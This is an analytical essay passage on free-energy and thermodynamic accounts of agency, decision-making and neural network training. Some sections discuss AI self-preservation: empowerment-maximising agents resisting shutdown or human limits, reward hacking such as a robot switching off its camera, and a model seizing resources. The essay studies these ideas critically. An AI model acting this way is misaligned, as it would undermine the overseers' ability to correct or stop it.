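This doesn't follow, because people can make a thing persist without any action on its part. A painting may last for centuries because curators control the humidity around it. A language model's weights last because engineers store copies, replace broken disks and pay for electricity, and the model's own output may contribute nothing.

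The steady-state version of the theory can even imply the opposite. If a company switches a chatbot off from midnight to six every night, being off at three in the morning is one of the chatbot's usual states. In the theory, the chatbot therefore "expects" to be off at that hour, just as the house with the broken boiler "prefers" to be cold, and staying on would be the surprising outcome.

Anyone making this argument also needs to specify what persists. It could be a file of weights, a conversation that ends after ten minutes, or the whole service, including its staff. The service does act to keep itself running, but mostly through its staff.

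Competition between models gives a better reason to expect something like self-preservation. Companies keep the models that people use and retire the others, so a model that users don't want to give up may last longer. Wheat has spread in a similar way, because it is useful to farmers. This would favour models that please people or make people depend on them, and could work against models that resist their operators.

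An agent might also resist being switched off because shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. This resistance depends on the agent's goal and what it knows, not on how long it has existed. Researchers could distinguish it from a general drive to persist by giving an agent a task it completes best by letting itself be switched off, such as saving electricity. An agent that pursues only its task should then accept the shutdown.

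The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who both write about AI consciousness, put more weight on how living things maintain themselves. An organism must keep regulating and repairing its body to survive, so some outcomes are good or bad for the organism itself. Present AI systems rely on people for this work, which suggests that they have no concerns of their own. One reply is that depending on others doesn't remove a being's concerns, since a patient on life support still has them. Looking after oneself doesn't seem to be enough to have concerns either, because a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger and few people think it cares about its battery. A defender could answer that the patient's cells still repair themselves, unlike the vacuum cleaner's circuits. But even if the argument is right and AI systems have no concerns, they may not be safe, since a chess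 program has none and still beats its opponents.

### Deep alignment

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, agrees that present AI systems can't truly care about anything. He considers a machine having values necessary for "deep" alignment. He argues that living things are motivated by maximising entropy under constraints, and that a machine would need to work the same way to have values at all.

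One of his examples is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions control what happens next. It is the highest value the agent can achieve for

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

Here H(S) is the Shannon entropy of the states that follow, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. An agent in a room with four unlocked doors, each leading somewhere different, has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If someone locks the doors, its empowerment falls to zero. Empowerment is also zero if a trapdoor drops the agent somewhere random whatever it does, because its actions don't affect where it lands.

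Kiefer adds that a machine would have motives of its own only if its physical dynamics directly carried out its reasoning, so that its software would be lost when its hardware failed. He thinks living things use random fluctuations to produce behaviour, whereas engineers design digital computers to suppress them. On this view, a digital agent would have no motives of its own even if it minimised free energy.

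Kiefer argues that this lack of real motivation predicts reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designer didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so it sees no mess. He also imagines a language model that takes control of resources to make its input easy to predict, much as Kulveit and colleagues feared.

Animals have motives of their own and do similar things. Rats with electrodes in certain parts of their brains will press a lever for stimulation and neglect their food, and people become addicted to drugs. The mathematics of empowerment doesn't support the condition about hardware either, because a digital agent can also calculate and maximise empowerment. If a digital copy of an agent chose every action with the same probabilities as the original, it would hack rewards just as often. Kiefer could still be right that only the original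 has desires, but that wouldn't change how either agent behaves.

Building machines this way could also make them less safe. An agent has no options once it is switched off, so one that maximised empowerment would have a reason to avoid being switched off. It might also stop people from making decisions that limit it. Kiefer accepts that AI with real motives could be self-interested, but he thinks people could teach it values through education and culture, as they teach one another. He also doubts that agency is fundamentally a drive for self-preservation at any cost. The formula for empowerment does not rule out such a drive, so designers would have to add constraints that make the agent accept being switched off. Choosing constraints that work is already a central problem in aligning ordinary AI systems.

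Engineers have begun to build hardware that computes with random fluctuations, so researchers could test the link to reward hacking. They could train two agents with the same model, reward and amount of randomness, one on this hardware and one on a digital computer, then place both in environments with known loopholes. If Kiefer is right, the digital agent should exploit the loopholes more often.

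## Is every optimiser a free-energy minimiser?

Song and colleagues started from an agent's answers and fitted a potential to them. Decision theorists can instead start from what an agent wants and calculate how often it will choose each action. The result has the form of a free energy, and some researchers conclude that optimisation in general is a thermodynamic or information-theoretic process.

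### The price of a good decision

In standard decision theory, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, object that this ignores the effort of finding that action. For example, a predator would eat an antelope that stopped to compare every escape route.

They give the agent a default p₀, which is how often it would take each action if it didn't think at all, and charge it for departing from this default. The agent chooses the probabilities p that maximise

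Σ p(a)u(a) − (1/β) KL[p ‖ p₀].

Here u(a) is the utility of action a, and a larger β makes thinking cheaper. The solution is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βu(a)).

Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, the default is to take each half the time, and β is 2. The better action then gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Dividing the divergence from the default, 0.328 nats, by β gives a penalty of 0.164, so the objective is 0.881 − 0.164, or 0.717. An agent that always took the better action would score only 0.653, because its penalty would be 0.347. An agent that kept to the default would score 0.5.

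With its sign reversed, this objective has the form U − TS, apart from a constant, where the energy is −u and the temperature is 1/β. At zero temperature, there is no penalty on thinking and the agent maximises utility. In this sense, every utility maximiser is a free-energy minimiser. The solution also has the form of Bayes' rule, which is why control-as-inference leads to the same formula.

Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three assumptions: it depends only on probabilities, it adds up over successive steps, and it is higher for less probable states. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. The factor 1/β converts information into whatever resource the agent uses, such as time or money. With a gas particle in a box, storing one nat takes at least kT of work, but storing the same information by turning a train round takes far more. The formula therefore can't be used to calculate an agent's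 electricity use until someone measures this factor.

β also resembles a number of attempts. Someone who picks one of the two actions at random three times, and keeps the better of what they have found, ends up with the better action with probability 0.875. That is almost the same as the 0.88 for β = 2. Ortega and Braun use this to explain how an agent could behave as the formula describes without solving a harder problem than the one it started with. It only has to search until it runs out of time.

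### Utility as a code

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021), restates utility in terms of data compression. An efficient code describes each outcome in a number of bits equal to its surprisal under some model, so more probable outcomes get shorter descriptions. A designer can therefore turn utilities into code lengths by choosing a model that makes better outcomes more probable.

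If two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, the model can give them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so their descriptions take 0.585 and 1.585 bits. The average description length is then 1.585 minus the expected utility, so raising the expected utility shortens the average description by the same amount. The same method works for any utility function over a finite number of outcomes, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which action is best.

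The agent gets the shortest average description by producing the better outcome every time, like the agent that has soup every day, rather than by trying to match the model's probabilities.

### What would count against it

Either formula can be fitted to any behaviour. Suppose someone drinks tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest. With equal default probabilities and β = 1, Ortega and Braun's formula fits perfectly if tea has 0.85 more utility than coffee. If the person switched to coffee on 90 per cent of mornings, a different utility gap would fit just as well. Even a stone lying at the bottom of a hill maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to lying there and 0 to everything else. Critics of Friston's principle make the same complaint about preferences inferred from behaviour.

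The formula becomes testable if the researcher fixes the utilities in advance and holds β and the default constant. Doubling the difference in utility then squares the odds. In the two-action example, the odds would rise from about 7.4:1 to about 55:1, and the better action's probability from 0.88 to 0.98. If the measured probability were 0.93, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

Under the same assumptions, the formula implies that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. The formula predicts that the commuter will use each a third of the time, but most people would presumably keep driving half the time. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that critics have attacked choice rules with this property, and reply that a new option can change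 the default or β. A default of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus would solve the problem, but if a researcher chooses that default after watching the commuter, the formula has not predicted the commuter's behaviour.

*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) applies the formula to decisions with market feedback, where the default represents what people believed beforehand. A survey taken before the market opens could determine this default independently.

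### A cup of tea and a robot

Wentworth wanted to formalise the idea that optimising means pushing the world into a few states from many possible starting points. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines the same idea without mentioning utility. It describes an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way.

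A cup of tea seems to meet this definition. Whether it starts hot or iced, it ends up at room temperature, and if someone reheats it, it cools again. One answer is that thermal equilibrium isn't a small target, since it includes almost every possible arrangement of the molecules. For this reason, Flint regards the universe's drift towards maximum entropy as a weak case of optimisation at best.

But this answer works only for the tea and the room together. When 250 grams of tea cool from 80 to 20 °C, the tea loses about 195 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 214. The tea's molecules end up with far fewer possible arrangements than they started with, so anyone who counts only the tea has to accept it as an optimising system.

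An agent can overcome disturbances that the tea can't. In a vacuum flask, the tea stays hot for hours, but a robot meant to cool it would open the flask. In a sauna, the tea heats up, and the robot might carry it outside. This is a difference of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how many disturbances a system must overcome to count as an agent. *Defining optimization*, a description of a research project on this question, lists "trivial optimization" among its difficult cases. It says the question matters because the danger of powerful AI would come from its ability to strongly optimise its surroundings.

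Flint's definition has an advantage over the utility formulas because people can test a claim that something is an optimising system by interfering with the system. If someone says that a delivery robot will reach the right address from anywhere in a city, even if a road is closed, closing a road could prove them wrong.

### Keeping the future open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose a physical rule that would produce intelligent behaviour without any particular goal. They imagine a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures:

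F = T_c ∇S_c, where S_c = −k Σ P(path) ln P(path).

The sum runs over every path the system could take from its present state within time τ. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which S_c rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force.

Suppose a walker in a row of five squares steps left or right at random, but has to turn back at the ends. For paths of two steps, S_c is 0.69k from an end square, 1.04k from the square next to it and 1.39k from the middle. The force therefore pushes the walker towards the middle, as it pushed a particle towards the middle of a box in Wissner-Gross and Freer's first simulation.

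In the second example, the force moved a cart so that it swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. In the third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, releasing another disc from inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments worked together to pull a string and bring an object within reach. These behaviours appeared only if the force was strong enough and its time horizon, τ, was long enough. For the pole, τ had to be longer than the time taken by half a swing.

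These results show that a rule without a specific goal can solve several puzzles. But the puzzles suit the rule, because each solution gives the discs or the pole more ways to move. The researchers also chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone.

The main objection is that Wissner-Gross and Freer assert the force and don't derive it from known physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecules have more crumpled arrangements than straight ones and are moving among these arrangements now. Paths that a real particle in a box hasn't taken don't pull on it. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that without their force the particle would only diffuse, and its most likely position would not move. They "explicitly propose" a link between intelligence and entropy, and they assume that driven systems are biased towards maximum entropy production,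 which the evidence does not support as a general law.

Something also has to predict the possible futures. The computer program does this in the simulations, and Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could sample futures from a learned model of its world. The agent would then need a good model before the force could make it act intelligently. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper "provocative" and "not science as usual" in Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*.

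Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the theory as a guide to building AI and an explanation of how a superintelligence might come to dominate the world. An agent that followed the rule would have a reason to avoid being locked up, but the paper doesn't show that AI systems trained in other ways will follow it. The rule also differs from empowerment, which Kiefer discusses, because S_c includes variety that the agent doesn't control, such as where a trapdoor drops it.

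### The learning rate as a temperature

Thermodynamic mathematics is easier to test in neural network training, where researchers set the supposed temperature themselves and can measure the results. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way downhill. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. The weights jitter because each batch gives a different estimate of the slope.

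The preprint by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, pictures the loss as a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training drifts slowly along the river while the weights bounce between the valley's sides. If a weight is a distance x from the bottom and the loss there is ax²/2, one step changes x to

x − η(ax + noise).

The noise spreads x out and the slope pulls it back. For small η, the variance of x settles at ηv/2a, where v is the variance of the noise. The average extra loss is a/2 times this, or ηv/4, which doesn't depend on the steepness a. Similarly, springs at the same temperature hold the same average energy regardless of their stiffness. The learning rate therefore acts like a temperature, though it is unrelated to the physical temperature of the chips.

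Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They held η at 0.0006 for most of the training and lowered it to various final values over the last 1,000 steps. For the larger final values, the loss was

3.145 + 110η.

Halving the final learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 thus lowers the loss from 3.211 to 3.178. The theory predicts the straight line, but the researchers fitted its slope to the data. The line fails at low rates, because it implies that a final rate of zero is best, whereas the lowest loss came at about 0.00005. Liu and colleagues explain that the learning rate η also controls how fast the weights move, so if it falls too quickly, the weights don't have time to settle.

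From this trade-off they derive the best way to lower the rate. It should drop at once to η/2 and then follow

(η/2) / (1 + t/h), with h = 2/(aη).

In a simulation with 10,000 equally steep directions, a = 2 and η = 0.1, the predicted h was 10 steps, and the final loss was lowest at that value. In a language model the directions differ in steepness, and each would need its own h. Liu and colleagues point out that the curve resembles schedules that others had already found to work better than the common ones, but this explains those schedules' success only after the fact.

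### Entropic forces in training

The jitter should also create a force that pushes weights towards wider parts of the valley, because the same noise raises the loss less there. If strong enough, this force could stop a model from moving down the river. To test for it, Liu and colleagues trained models at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for different lengths of time, always ending at 0.0006. Without the force, 1,000 steps at the highest rate should make roughly as much progress as 2,000 at the middle one. The results nearly agreed, with slightly lower losses at the lower rates, so the force seems to be weak, at least early in training.

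Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive a related force from training's finite steps. A step of size η has almost the same effect as smooth descent on the original loss plus an extra term, η/4 times the squared gradient. For a loss of x²/2 and η = 0.1, one step multiplies x by 0.9. Smooth descent would multiply it by 0.905 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the corrected loss. The researchers call the extra term an entropy, though it measures gradient size, not uncertainty.

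The theory predicts that lowering the learning rate will make gradients grow, because it weakens the penalty on them. Gradients did grow when the researchers first cut the rate while training an image classifier. The theory also predicts that, without weight decay, the layers of a common type of network will come to have equal average squared gradients, and a two-layer network moved towards this balance. In a simple linear network, the theory correctly predicted the boundary beyond which training becomes unstable. But when the valley kept getting steeper, training ended in a phase that the extra term can't explain, which Ziyin and colleagues attribute to effects that their approximation leaves out.

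### Free energy and an ideal gas

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, a 2025 preprint by Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, tests whether training minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the weights as they jitter. The researchers chose the temperature T at each learning rate so that the minimum fell where training settled, so that match is not evidence for the theory. The evidence is that a suitable T exists over a wide range of learning rates and rises with them, which could have turned out to be false.

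It did so for a small image classifier that couldn't memorise its training data. For a version eight times as wide, T fell towards zero at low learning rates. When a network fits every example perfectly, every batch gives a gradient of zero, so the noise disappears as the network approaches that point. The learning rate alone therefore doesn't determine the temperature.

A second preprint from the same group, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), adds pressure and volume to the analogy. It concerns networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Noise pushes the weights outwards and weight decay, of strength λ, pulls them in, much as pressure compresses a gas. If r is the overall size of the weights, r²/2 corresponds to the volume,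 and r should be proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying η by 16 with λ fixed should then double r. A classifier with 43,692 weights followed this rule closely except when η and λ were both large.

The gas analogy also predicts how entropy depends on the two settings:

∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln λ = (d − 1)/2,

where d is the number of weights. After the researchers smoothed their noisy entropy estimates, the two sides agreed to within about 3 per cent.

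The rule for r accounts for much of this agreement. The entropy includes a term (d − 1) ln r, which alone gives the right-hand side. The remaining entropy describes how the directions of the weights vary, and it cancels if it depends only on the product of η and λ. The equation follows from these two facts without any mention of a gas, but the measurement could still have contradicted it, because a real network's weights need not vary in this way.
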